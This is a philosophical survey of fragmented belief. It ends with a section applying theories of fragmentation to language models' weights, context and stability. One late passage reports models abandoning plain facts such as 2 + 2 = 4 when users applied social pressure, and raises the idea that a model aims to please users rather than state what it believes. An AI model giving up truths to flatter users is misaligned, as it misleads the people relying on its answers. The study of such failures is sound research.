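Fragments also have to update at different rates. If all new evidence changed every fragment, the fragments would grow more alike, and it would be hard to see how anyone became fragmented. Lucille learned Gretl's name by watching the film, but she couldn't use it for every purpose. Egan suggests that during the power cut, his friend updated beliefs about the TV but not about the computer. He thinks a full theory should describe which evidence reaches which fragment, but no one has worked this out in detail.

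Lewis's rule for what a person believes overall was that one fragment is enough. Elga and Rayo reject the equivalent rule for access tables. They think we should say that someone believes something when their table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with that belief. By this standard, the person stuck on the puzzle does believe that "dreamt" ends in "mt", because one blank row doesn't outweigh all the others. A more evenly split case, like the witness's, may have no simple answer.

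### Thinking a problem through

Elga and Rayo also use the tables to describe people who are good at logic without being perfect. It sounds easy to require that a person's probabilities respect every obvious inference. For example, nobody should think "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny". But suppose that each sentence in a long proof obviously follows from the one before. If *q*(*A*) is the probability that a person gives to *A*, respecting each step means that

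*q*(*A*₁) ≤ *q*(*A*₂) ≤ … ≤ *q*(*A*ₙ).

So *q*(*A*₁) ≤ *q*(*A*ₙ), even if an expert would need hours to see that the last sentence follows from the first. A person with a single set of probabilities who respects all the obvious inferences must therefore respect many difficult ones too.

With an access table, we can instead require people to get an inference right when they are attending to the sentences involved. Elga and Rayo imagine that Professor Moriarty offers Dr Watson a bet on this sentence, where S means "it is sunny", W means "it is windy", and the symbols &, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not":

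((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W)).

The bet costs £5 and pays £100 if the sentence is true, so it looks good to anyone who gives the sentence more than a 5% chance. Watson at first thinks it could well be true, but then he works through its parts. The opening bracket, (S & ¬W) ∨ S, is true exactly when it is sunny, and the closing one, (S & W) ∨ W, exactly when it is windy. The part in between is true only when it is not both, so the sentence is a contradiction, and Watson declines the bet.

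Each step in Watson's thinking makes another piece of information about the sentence available, until the pieces together rule the sentence out. Stopping to think can also be rational in the ordinary way, because a little effort may save him £5. In Elga and Rayo's simple model, every row of the table gains each new piece of logical information. They accept that in a more realistic model some rows would probably miss it, as Egan's account of learning would suggest.

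### Belief as an answer to a question

On Yalcin's view, as Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal explain in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, a belief relates a person, a question and an answer to that question. A question sorts the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer.

Jack's trouble with his neighbour shows why the question could matter. Assume that everyone in the building lives alone in a single apartment. "Where does Beatrice Ogden live?" groups possible worlds by her apartment, and "Who lives in 23-H?" groups them by its occupant. Both groupings include the set of worlds in which Beatrice lives in 23-H. A theory that identifies beliefs by sets of worlds alone therefore can't distinguish the belief Jack can use from the one he seems to lack. If beliefs also depend on questions, he can have the belief as an answer to one question but not the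 other.

Question-relative belief can also block some inferences from a single belief, which Lewis's fragments can't do. A standard example is William III, king of England in the 1690s. Suppose he believed that he would avoid a war with France. Every world without a war with France is also a world without a nuclear war with France, so any fragment with the first belief would also have the second. But William could never have considered whether a war would be nuclear. If belief is relative to questions, we can say that he had no belief about nuclear war because he had never grasped the question.

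The view still implies some unwanted beliefs, though, and Kipper and colleagues argue that it runs into problems close to the ones it avoids. If someone accepts a sudoku's printed clues and rules as partial answers to the question "What goes in each square?", only one way of filling the grid remains, so on this view they should already believe the solution. A question like "Is 91 prime?" is worse, because the same answer is correct in every possible world, so the question can't be used to sort worlds by their answers.

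Egan suspects that Yalcin's model and access tables are versions of the same idea, and a question can serve as the condition in a row of an access table. But Elga and Rayo also allow other conditions. They describe a patient with brain damage who looked at a slot and could neither report its angle nor turn a card to match it. When asked to post the card through the slot, the patient immediately held it at the correct angle. Both tasks seem to involve the same question of how the slot is tilted. A defender of Yalcin could reply that posting the card involves a different question, about how to move one's hand. That may be right, but if every new task counts as a new question, it is hard to say how the two theories differ.

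### Is it irrational to be fragmented?

Lewis's beliefs about Princeton included at least one mistake, but the preface paradox is the usual argument that even a fully rational person could have inconsistent beliefs. Anna, a historian, has good evidence for every claim in her new book. She also knows that she is fallible, so she writes in the preface that the book contains at least one false claim. If the book makes 300 claims and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). She seems right to believe each claim and the preface, but these beliefs can't all be true.

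Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, argues that Anna has no conflicting rational beliefs. Lai says the demand for consistency assumes a unified belief system, so it doesn't apply to Anna if hers is fragmented, as Lai thinks ordinary people's are. If hers is unified, she can recall every claim in the book along with her reasons for it, and then she has no good reason to write the preface. Lai compares this to a book with just two claims, where someone who clearly remembered the case for both would find it absurd to add that one was false.

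Neither half of this argument seems to work. If the demand for consistency doesn't apply to Anna, she may be free of blame, but her beliefs still can't all be true. A perfect memory would not remove the small risk of error in each claim. The chance of at least one error is about 2% with two claims and about 95% with 300. Lai worries that such doubts lead to scepticism, since an evil demon could always be deceiving us, but Anna can expect that one of her claims is wrong without doubting any particular one.

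Littlejohn (2024), in *Are there counterexamples to the consistency principle?*, gives a case in which memory hardly matters. After an unseen roll of a die, each number from 1 to 6 probably didn't come up, yet one of them must have. A lottery with a million tickets makes the same point for anyone who thinks a probability of five in six is too low for belief. Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, reaches the same conclusion as Lai from a different theory of belief, so the matter isn't settled. But if Anna's beliefs are both rational and inconsistent, inconsistency alone can't make fragmentation irrational.

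Fragmentation may even be the best option available. In *Seeing and believing* (2008), Egan argued that people's beliefs are divided among several systems, and that this division can be useful. If we can't help forming some beliefs unreliably, it is better to keep those beliefs from affecting the rest. For instance, if the evidence favours a claim, someone who believes it in one fragment and is undecided in another is closer to the evidence than someone who consistently denies it. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, similarly holds that drawing on an inconsistent set of beliefs is generally better than forcing the whole set to be consistent.

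This tolerance must have some limit. Bendana (2024), in *Fragmentation and Some Applications*, points out that if no rule of rationality applies across fragments, no conflict between them can be irrational, however extreme. Möller Kalpak (2020) worries that Yalcin's model, without further constraints, would count even delusions as rational. Elga and Rayo take a more ordinary case from Eric Schwitzgebel. Juliet has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that the races do not differ in intelligence. Yet when she helps to hire an office manager, no black applicant ever seems to her the most intelligent, even when one is.

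Juliet would be at fault even if each fragment were consistent. She has the information that should correct her impressions, but it has no effect in a situation where other people depend on her judgment. Egan suggests a standard that fits her case, which is whether information is available where it is likely to be useful. Someone driving around Baltimore needs their beliefs about Baltimore, but it does no harm if their beliefs about New Brunswick are unavailable. He leaves open whether failing this standard is irrational or a fault of some other kind.

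A person who notices a conflict also has to decide what to change. Egan thinks it would be sensible to compare the evidence for the conflicting beliefs and drop the one with less support. Dropping one belief would not have been enough in Lewis's Princeton case, because he eventually concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast to southwest, 45 degrees away from either direction he had believed in. His two fragments were right to agree that the street and the railway were parallel, but the beliefs on which they differed were both wrong.

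## Are belief fragments separate stores in memory?

Lewis thought that either the way his mind stored his beliefs about Princeton or the way it used them kept them from "appearing all at once", but he left open which. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) argue that the cause is storage. They use experiments from psychology to support the view that the mind keeps beliefs in separate structures, much as a computer keeps data in separate files. The experiments give good evidence that what people can recall and use depends on their situation, but they don't show that memory is divided into separate stores. Some philosophers think we can describe the same behaviour without fragments of any kind.

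### One web or many fragments

Bendaña and Mandelbaum contrast their view with the idea that all of a person's beliefs form a single web. They think this web view is an assumption of many models of the mind, though they don't claim that any philosopher accepts every part of it as they define it.

| Topic | Single web | Fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | One database holds all beliefs (Unity) | Separate structures hold information, and the mind can open each independently (Isolation) |
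| Revision | Depends on the person's whole set of beliefs (Quineanism, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine) | Normally happens in one fragment at a time (Locality) |
| Contradictions | When one belief changes, the others adjust to stay consistent (Consistency) | A contradiction within a fragment prompts revision, but one between fragments need not (Inconsistency) |
| Copies | Memory holds each belief only once (Uniqueness) | Different fragments may hold copies of the same belief (Redundancy) |
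| Resistance to change | Greatest for beliefs whose revision would require the most other changes (Conservatism) | Greatest for beliefs with the most copies (Multiple Resistance) |

These views lead to opposite predictions. If beliefs form a web, people should remove contradictions as they learn, and their beliefs about logic and mathematics should be the hardest to change because so many other beliefs depend on them. If beliefs are fragmented, people should have many contradictory beliefs. They should also hold most firmly to beliefs about themselves, because Bendaña and Mandelbaum suppose that nearly every fragment contains a copy of these beliefs.

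Bendaña and Mandelbaum's most distinctive prediction is that changing irrelevant features of the context can draw out independent responses to the same thing. That would be hard to explain if a person always drew on everything they believed. On the web view, for example, moving to another room shouldn't affect someone's answer to a question unless the room has something to do with the question.

### Associations that come back

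Suppose a dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In another room, the bell rings repeatedly without food until the dog stops salivating. When the dog returns to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again without further training. Psychologists call this renewal, and they have found it in people too. In one study of rats, the response came back even after 160 trials meant to extinguish it. An extinguished response can also return just because time has passed.

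Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain renewal by saying that the dog recorded the link between bell and food in a fragment tied to the first room. The later training changed a different fragment, so the original link was still there when the dog returned.

However, the room was relevant, because food followed the bell in one room and not in the other. A dog with a single, consistent web of beliefs could have learned both facts. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that their account in effect treats the association as a relation between bell, food and context, but a single web could contain that relation too. It is harder to explain in this way why a response returns after a delay, since the passing of time doesn't indicate that the food is back.

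They offer a similar explanation for implicit bias, the automatic associations that can affect how people treat members of a group. Researchers can reduce measured bias, but it often returns after a short delay. If a biased association is stored in many copies, an exercise that changes one will leave the others to influence the next test. But one of the two studies they cite, by Devine and colleagues, reported a long-term reduction, so the bias doesn't always return. A temporary reduction could also occur without copies, since an exercise might bring counterexamples to mind for an afternoon without altering the association.

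### Contradictions, guesses and the self

In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. In one message they read that the room where the fire started contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and in the next that it didn't. Ten minutes after the last message, 90% of those who had read the correction still referred to these materials when answering questions about the fire, even though over 90% also remembered the correction. When asked why the fire had spread so quickly, one person wrote that oil fires are hard to put out.

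Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that readers store the original claim in one fragment and the correction in another. But the correction came in the very next message, in the same room and about the same fire. If readers had stored both messages in one fragment, the contradiction should have prompted a revision, so Bendaña and Mandelbaum have to assume that a new fragment opened between the two messages. A simpler explanation is that the correction left readers without a cause for the fire, so they kept using the only one they had been given.

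Fazio and colleagues (2015) found a clearer sign that people can hold contradictory information. Reading that a sari is a short pleated skirt worn by Scots made people more inclined to call the statement true, even if they could answer "kilt" when asked what that skirt is called.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite an experiment in which Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people to guess, for example, what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that if people had used all their information the first time, a second guess could only add noise. They think the second guess drew on a different fragment with its own errors.

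But averaging reduces noise even if both guesses come from a single store. Suppose a person's information puts them 10 points too high, and each guess also has random noise with a standard deviation of 8 points. The average squared error of one guess is 10² + 8² = 164. Averaging two guesses halves the noise term, so the error falls to 10² + 8²/2 = 132. A long delay would help because people would be less likely to remember their first guess and stay close to it. The result therefore shows that people don't always give their best estimate, but not that they have several stores.

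The evidence about the self comes from studies of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions conflict. People who go through a harsh initiation tend to like the group more than people who had an easy one. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think these people reason unconsciously that only an idiot would suffer so much for a group they disliked, that they are not idiots, and so that they must like it. The effect disappears in people with low self-esteem, which fits this explanation. But people may protect a good opinion of themselves just because they want to keep it, however many copies of it are stored in memory.

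The comparison with mathematics is also weaker than it looks. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say people would readily accept from experts that 2 + 2 need not equal 4 in some unusual algebra. But someone who accepts this has learned about a different algebra, and can do so without changing any beliefs about ordinary arithmetic.

### Filing by place

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also suggest how the fragments might work, though they call this part speculative. When you enter a new place, your mind opens a new fragment with the place as its heading. If you learn the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert, your mind stores it under Bar Bert, and a reminder of the café should make the word easier to recall. When you need information, your mind first searches the fragment that is already open, then looks for one with a suitable heading, and searches the largest fragment only if the other searches fail.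 If two fragments that contradict each other are open at once, they merge, and the weaker belief is deleted or set aside.

An experiment by Hupbach and colleagues (2008) fits this proposal well. People memorised twenty objects and later learned a second set. Before learning the second set, some people returned to the original room and answered a question about the first session. When they later tried to recall the first set, they often included objects from the second, but they didn't include objects from the first set when recalling the second. People who learned the second set in a different room and without a reminder mixed up far fewer objects, about equally in both directions. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, the reminder reopened the first fragment, and people stored the new objects in it.

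A single store could produce the same errors if each memory carried labels for the sessions it was associated with. After the reminder, the second set of objects would have received labels for both sessions, while the first set would have kept only its own.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit in a footnote that this kind of problem is general. If someone remembers the word "pusillanimous" in one café but not in another, the word may be in a separate store that they can't access in the second café. Or it may be in the same store as everything else, and nothing in the second café directs the search to it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between these possibilities, because they define stores partly by the patterns of access those stores allow. They say they have "absolutely no idea" how to approach the question of what evidence could distinguish poor organisation from a poor search.

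Their experiments therefore support selective access much better than separate stores. Bendaña's 2024 dissertation defines fragmentation, at a minimum, as the view that people's access to information is selective. In the earlier chapter, he and Mandelbaum write that they haven't shown the web view to be false and that they suspect the truth lies between the two views.

### Norby's objection

Norby (2014) argues in *Against fragmentation* that fragments only redescribe the behaviour they are supposed to explain. He discusses a man called Magellan, whose beliefs about two streets conflict much as Lewis's did, and asks what in Magellan's mind could be a fragment.

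Belief fragments might be memory systems of the kind psychologists already recognise. For instance, psychologists widely accept that knowledge about living things depends on a different system from knowledge about objects such as tools. But what a person recalls also depends on cues, and a cue can bring back some memories in a system without the others. Suppose someone believes that octopuses have eight legs, that octopuses aren't arachnids, and that every eight-legged creature is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus may bring the first two beliefs to mind but not the third. A fragmentationist would have to put these beliefs in different fragments even though they belong to the same memory system. Norby also doubts that networks of associated memories could serve as fragments, because the links in them can be temporary, depend on context and work better in one direction than the other.

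Perhaps fragments are only a useful way to model belief, with no particular basis in psychology. We might then propose that if you believe something, you will act as though it is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. Norby replies that calling a fragment active only means that its contents are guiding the person. The rule is then circular, because it amounts to saying that people act as though something is true when they are disposed to do so. Psychologists can make the rule informative by finding out when particular memories come to mind. For example, the letters "Sal" may help someone recall that the capital of Oregon is Salem. But once we know that, we can predict the person's answer without mentioning fragments.

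A fragmentationist could retreat to the weaker claim that people act on each of their beliefs in some circumstances, but this doesn't distinguish belief from other states of mind. Suppose a friend says that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat. A listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may talk as though it were, to keep the conversation going. The listener temporarily accepts that the tooth is gold, as a defence lawyer might accept that a client is innocent, but doesn't believe it. Norby thinks the traditional view does distinguish acceptance from belief, because on that view people act on their beliefs across a wide range of circumstances. He grants that the view doesn't account for the Magellan case.

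### How well do the replies work?

Elga and Rayo reply that access tables with reasonably broad conditions explain behaviour by revealing patterns in it. This seems right, because such a table lets us predict how someone will do on word puzzles they haven't seen. They deliberately leave the mechanism open so that they can say two creatures have the same information even if their minds are built very differently. They compare this to decision theory, which assigns people degrees of belief without describing what produces them.

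The gold tooth example is also less of a problem than Norby suggests. If, during the conversation, someone offered the listener a bet that the tooth was gold, the listener would decline, whereas Magellan would bet on the directions he was giving. A belief in an active fragment should guide many kinds of choice in that situation, while a claim accepted for the sake of conversation guides little beyond what the person says. This reply works only if each row of an access table covers both talking and betting, which is another reason not to divide the rows too finely.

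Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory allows a different reply, because it specifies when a fragment will open without defining this by the resulting behaviour. In a review of *The Fragmented Mind*, which includes their chapter, Aronowitz (2023) says that triviality is not a problem for fragments of this sort. If they are real parts of a mind, the number it has is a fact that doesn't depend on what is convenient for a theorist.

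Norby could still answer that the findings about rooms and reminders explain the evidence without fragments. Fragments would add to the explanation if beliefs came to mind in groups, so that a reminder of one belief made the rest of its fragment easier to use. Bendaña and Mandelbaum predict this, and the blue basket experiment gives it some support. But their rules are loose enough that any concept can become a heading if it matters enough to the person, and in the warehouse study they have to assume that a new fragment opened with no change of place. Egan thinks their proposal may also fail to explain the chess player who plays well while giving bad advice, since both happen in the same room at the same time.

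*Belief Fragments and Mental Files* (Murez, 2021) compares fragments with mental files, each of which holds information about a single thing. Someone who doesn't realise that Havel the playwright and Havel the politician were the same man has two files for him. Murez argues that files and fragments explain different things, and defends a model of belief that includes both. But he says that both risk being "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". Norby's objection has the same structure. Adding files to the theory doesn't settle whether fragments are separate stores, since we would need evidence for the files' boundaries too.

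*Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* raises a similar dilemma about bias. If beliefs are dispositions, fragmentation only restates the conflict between what people say and how they react. If beliefs are stored representations, differences in access explain the conflict, and fragmentation adds nothing. The second point is hard to answer as long as nobody can tell whether a belief is in a separate, inaccessible store or a memory search just failed to find it.

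Aronowitz adds that theories of fragmentation tend to overlook the environment. Egan thinks Lucille needed the same information to answer both questions about Gretl. Aronowitz disagrees, because only one of the questions gave Lucille the name. Someone who remembered only that the name began with G could guess the answer to that question but not the other. Some apparent fragmentation may therefore be a sensible response to different evidence.

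### In between believing and not believing

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2010) describes conflicts of this kind without dividing the mind into parts. One of his examples is Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. The next morning he drives towards the bridge anyway, remembers the email when he sees the bridge, and makes the same mistake the following day. He also asks his wife to collect the dry cleaning, forgetting that his new route goes past the shop.

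Schwitzgebel thinks neither "yes" nor "no" is quite right when we ask whether Ben believes that the bridge is closed. If believing something means having a cluster of dispositions, a person can have some of them and lack others. He compares this to asking whether a computer is stable when it usually works but tends to crash after printing. You might say "yes" to a child who wants to play games on it and "no" to a friend who needs to print a dissertation, but an accurate answer would say when it crashes.

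Schwitzgebel argues that other theories of belief should allow for in-between cases too. A stored representation may play only part of a belief's normal role, and a belief attributed to someone may fit only part of their behaviour. He treats Juliet, who sincerely defends racial equality but underrates black applicants, as another in-between case. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2021), he argues that full belief requires people to "walk the walk" as well as sincerely agree. He defends this standard on the practical ground that it directs attention to what matters most about belief.

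This view avoids Norby's objection because Schwitzgebel doesn't claim that being in between explains Ben's driving. But we would still have to find out when Ben will forget, and a careful list of his dispositions might look a lot like an access table. Egan says it is an open question how different the two approaches are. One difference is that a fragmentationist expects a person to follow one consistent picture at a time for any given purpose, while Schwitzgebel's view allows any mix of dispositions. Juliet's case seems to favour Schwitzgebel's view, if she can argue for equality and underrate an applicant in the same meeting.

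### Alief

Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2007) divides such cases differently. She describes visitors to a glass walkway about 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. They believe it is safe, or they wouldn't step onto it, but many hesitate or feel dizzy. Gendler says they have an "alief", an automatic state that combines how things appear, a feeling and an urge to act. The glass looks like empty air, which frightens the visitors and makes them want to retreat.

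Gendler gives another example from her own life. She had left her wallet at home and borrowed some cash from a friend. While she was thanking him and explaining that she didn't have her wallet, she was searching her bag for it to put the money in. This is awkward for the idea that people act against a belief because it is in a closed fragment, since she was stating the belief as she searched. A fragmentationist would have to say that one fragment guided her speech while another guided her hands. Gendler also denies that she was somewhere between believing and not believing. She thinks she fully believed that the wallet was at home, and that a habit set off by the cash moved her hands.

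Alief explains the walkway and wallet cases well, but Juliet's case less well. On this approach, she has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs. Schwitzgebel objects that we can criticise her for what she assumes about people's intelligence, and that a well-timed argument might sometimes change her reaction. Choosing an office manager also takes more thought than reaching for a wallet.

### What the views require of memory

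On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's view, Ben must keep lasting, separate records of the old route and the closure. But when he reaches the bridge and remembers the email, both fragments should be open, so under the view's merging rule they should merge and leave him with one consistent belief. To explain his mistake the next morning, Bendaña and Mandelbaum would have to say that a copy of the old belief survived elsewhere, or that his mind had only set it aside.

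Gendler's approach requires Ben to have a habit, learned over many mornings, that persists after he changes his mind about the route. The habit must come from a kind of learning that is slow to change when he reads an email, but it doesn't require a second, contradictory belief about the bridge.

Access tables require only that Ben, after reading the email, can use the news for some purposes and not for others. They don't specify how his mind does this. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with a bookseller, whose customers may not care whether a book was already in the warehouse or printed when they ordered it. Similarly, Ben's mind could store the belief that the bridge is closed, or work it out from other information when something prompts him.

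Schwitzgebel's view assumes the least, because it makes no claim about records, copies or habits. It only requires that Ben's tendencies last long enough for us to describe them, whatever sustains them.

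## Can a model's beliefs be fragmented if it keeps no memory between conversations?

Ben keeps driving towards the closed bridge, but he remembers the email about the closure once he gets there. A language model that is given the news in one conversation has no trace of it in the next, unless someone puts it into the prompt. The information in the model's weights does last between conversations, as a person's fragments last from one day to the next, and different prompts bring out different parts of it. This is enough for fragmentation in Elga and Rayo's sense, where information is available for some purposes and not for others, but not for everything Bendaña and Mandelbaum mean by the word, because a conversation can't change the weights.

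Philosophers have written little about this question. Friedman and Duede raise fragmented belief as a problem for truth probes, but nobody seems to have applied the main theories of fragmentation to language models in detail. Applying those theories to models therefore relies mostly on inference from work about people.

### What a model keeps and what it loses

| | Weights | Context window | Saved notes |
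|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | What the model learned in training | The current conversation and any instructions | Facts about a user or task from earlier conversations |
| How long they last | Until the developer trains or edits the model again | Until the conversation ends | Until someone deletes or replaces them |
| Does talking to the model change them? | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Which conversations use them? | All | One | Later ones with the same user or on the same project |

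Only some products save notes from conversations. They add these notes to later prompts without changing the model's weights, so the model doesn't remember earlier conversations but can read notes about them.

A model that keeps no notes between conversations still stores information, but it can't revise that information in a way that lasts. People with severe amnesia who can't form new memories are in a similar position. They may still believe that Paris is in France, and they may recall a fact in one situation but not in another.

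Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument by Grace Helton that could rule out beliefs in models. Helton holds that you believe something only if you are obliged to change your mind when the evidence against it is strong, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't do. A system that can't revise its views would therefore have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation. A model shown Einstein and Gandhi paired with their nationalities, for example, will give Marie Curie's nationality when her name comes next. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-2 improved with more examples, much as an ideal reasoner would.

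This reply applies only to some kinds of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish occurrent beliefs, which are in use at the moment, from dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when thinking about something else. In a model, the occurrent beliefs would be in the activity that a prompt sets off, and the dispositional ones would be in the weights. They allow that a model might have only occurrent beliefs, with weights that guide its behaviour but don't respond to evidence. In that case there would be little to fragment. The person stuck on the "mt" puzzle counts as fragmented because they believe something about "dreamt" even while they aren't thinking of the word.

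Anyone who thinks a model's beliefs are fragmented must therefore either count what is in the weights as belief or use a weaker word. Bendaña and Mandelbaum invite readers who dislike their use of "belief" to read "information" instead, because we can still ask how a mind organises the information it stores.

Developers can make lasting changes to a model's weights by training it further or editing a particular fact. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) regard this as an outside modification rather than the model changing its mind for a reason. They also doubt that a system without perception could have evidence. That doubt has less force now that models run programs and read the error messages, but what a model learns this way is still lost once it leaves the context window.

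### Could the weights contain separate stores?

Some of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's five theses are about how a mind stores information, and those could be true of a model's weights. The theses about how a mind revises its beliefs are harder to apply to a model.

The reversal curse is the best candidate for separate storage. Berglund and colleagues (2024), whom Goldstein and Levinstein cite, found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Suppose a model is trained on the invented sentence "Ada Voss is the composer of *Winter Harbour*". It may then be able to answer what Ada Voss composed, but not who composed *Winter Harbour*. The fact seems to be stored in a way that lets the model retrieve it from the composer's name but not from the title. Elga and Rayo's Jack has the same trouble with his neighbour's name and apartment number.

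But a model doesn't need two separate stores of information to recall a fact in only one direction. Norby made this point about people, who often recall an association better in one direction than the other within a single memory system. The model may also have learned nothing in the reverse direction, in which case there is no second fragment. A model can answer both questions if the sentence about Ada Voss is in the prompt, so the difficulty lies in what training stores in the weights or in how the model retrieves it.

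One finding may also support redundancy, the thesis that a mind keeps several copies of one belief. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified self and that's not a bug*, Anthropic found that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. If each mechanism contains its own record of the colour, Claude has two copies of the fact. But the mechanisms may just do different jobs, one naming the colour and the other judging the sentence. Researchers could test this by editing the first mechanism until Claude called bananas blue. If Claude still confirmed that bananas are yellow, the second mechanism would have its own copy.

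Contradictions are easier to find, because the text that models learn from contradicts itself. Hofweber and colleagues report that in related experiments a model's internal probabilities reflected the degree of inconsistency in its training text. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum make the more specific claim that a contradiction prompts revision if it lies within one fragment and may persist if it lies between two. A model that notices a contradiction may correct its answer, but the correction doesn't change its weights, so the next conversation can begin with the same contradiction.

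The thesis that revision happens in one fragment at a time can be applied to training. A training step that teaches a model "A is B" without teaching it "B is A" revises its beliefs very locally. This pattern, known as the reversal curse, supports the thesis about as well as it supports separate storage.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also predict that the beliefs with the most copies will be the hardest to change, while the web view predicts that the hardest to change will be those that most other beliefs depend on. Sokol and colleagues chose claims that differ in how much depends on them. Counting and measurement rely on 2 + 2 = 4, while the researchers call the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain the most peripheral of their five. Models abandoned both in some conversations. Sokol and colleagues also describe work by Kim and Thorne, who found that models sometimes protected central facts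 but often treated all claims as equally open to revision. These results don't favour the copies view over the web view, because a fact like 2 + 2 = 4 is both central and extremely common in training text.

A model that has given up 2 + 2 = 4 will normally assert it again in a new conversation. This resembles renewal, in which a dog learns to respond to a bell in one room, stops responding in a second, and responds again on returning to the first. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain renewal by separate fragments of belief. The model's behavior doesn't require them, because its weights never changed and the new conversation doesn't contain the text that led it to give up the claim. This explanation doesn't apply to dogs, which do learn something lasting in the second room. But it shows that a single store of beliefs can produce this pattern, so a returning response is weak evidence for two stores.

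### An access table for a model

Elga and Rayo's access tables don't require lasting belief revision, and a row's condition can be a prompt. Here is an invented table for a model that learned in training that ibuprofen can harm people with kidney disease.

| Prompt | Information the model uses | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "Is ibuprofen safe with chronic kidney disease?" | Ibuprofen can harm damaged kidneys | Advises against it |
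| A user mentions kidney disease while planning a trip, then much later asks what to take for a sore knee | Ibuprofen relieves pain | Suggests ibuprofen |
| The same conversation, with a developer's instruction to check for medical conditions before recommending drugs | Both facts, and the user's condition | Suggests asking a doctor about paracetamol |
| A new conversation: "What can I take for a sore knee?" | Ibuprofen relieves pain | Suggests ibuprofen |

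The model suggests ibuprofen in two of the rows, for different reasons. In the new conversation, it has no information about the user's kidneys. Only the long conversation could be a case of fragmentation, because there the model suggests ibuprofen even though the warning is in its weights and the diagnosis is in its context window.

Every conversation starts from the same weights, so the table is the same for every user. This makes a model easier to study than a person. Someone who has heard the answer to the "mt" puzzle can't be stuck on it again, but a researcher can ask a model the sore knee question a thousand times without any attempt affecting the others. The replies will vary by chance, so a realistic table would show how often the model gives the warning in each row, perhaps 95% of the time in one and 20% in another.

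Norby's complaint that fragments only redescribe behaviour is more serious here because the number of possible prompts is unlimited, and not every wording should get its own row. For example, swapping the order of two investment portfolios can change a model's choice, but it doesn't add or hide information, so it shouldn't get a row. A good row also predicts more than one kind of behaviour. If the warning about ibuprofen is unavailable in long conversations about travel, we should expect the model to put ibuprofen on the packing list too.

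*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who does well on their own tutor's arithmetic tests but performs at chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor has probably been reusing questions and the student has memorised the answers, but the student could instead have an arithmetic fragment that they can access only on that tutor's tests. New sums from the same tutor would distinguish the two explanations, since a student who could do them would know some arithmetic and have trouble using it elsewhere. Similarly, we should say that information is available to a model in some row only if the model can answer new questions that depend on it.

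By these standards, the best evidence so far is against fragmentation, because one row would cover all sixteen of Smolin and Wilder's questions about a case. But their prompts are more like the direct question about ibuprofen than the long conversation about a trip.

### Are a model's tendencies stable enough?

Dispositionalists hold that beliefs are tendencies, and in one respect a model's tendencies are more stable than a person's. Until the developer changes the model or its settings, the same prompt should produce each possible reply about as often in June as it did in March. But the model's behavior can become unstable when the prompt changes slightly. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a small rewording leads a model to act differently, it is hard to see its actions as different means to one goal. They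 also cite Millière's argument that training meant to give models good values produces only shallow tendencies, which depend on the prompt.

Some dependence on context is reasonable. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other player, the responder, rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study by Mei and colleagues in which the GPT-3 version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had already played the responder. A person who had just played the responder might do the same.

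Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two answers to the problem of instability. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. The other is that the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people without believing them all. The second answer fits the models that gave up plain facts when a user appealed to friendship. It doesn't fit models that nearly always choose the same letter when options A and B are identical, because that choice wouldn't please anyone. Almost any reply could also be explained afterward as an attempt to please, so researchers would need to predict beforehand which replies a model would expect a user to like.

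Grzankowski and colleagues warn against concluding from a failure that a model lacks an ability altogether. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. People also make some of the same mistakes as models. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, as early models did, without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a bad enough pattern of errors would count against a model. They think the hard cases are models that do better than people at some tasks and make strange mistakes at others. The idea of fragmentation would also be useful in these cases.

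*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats stability as a matter of degree. Its method takes the probability a model gives to a statement and tests how far it stays above the model's threshold for belief when the model considers the statement alongside others that it doesn't reject. Someone who firmly believes that a bridge is closed should still believe it when reminded that the bridge is old. This test is gentler than an argument with a determined user because it adds only statements that the model accepts or leaves open.

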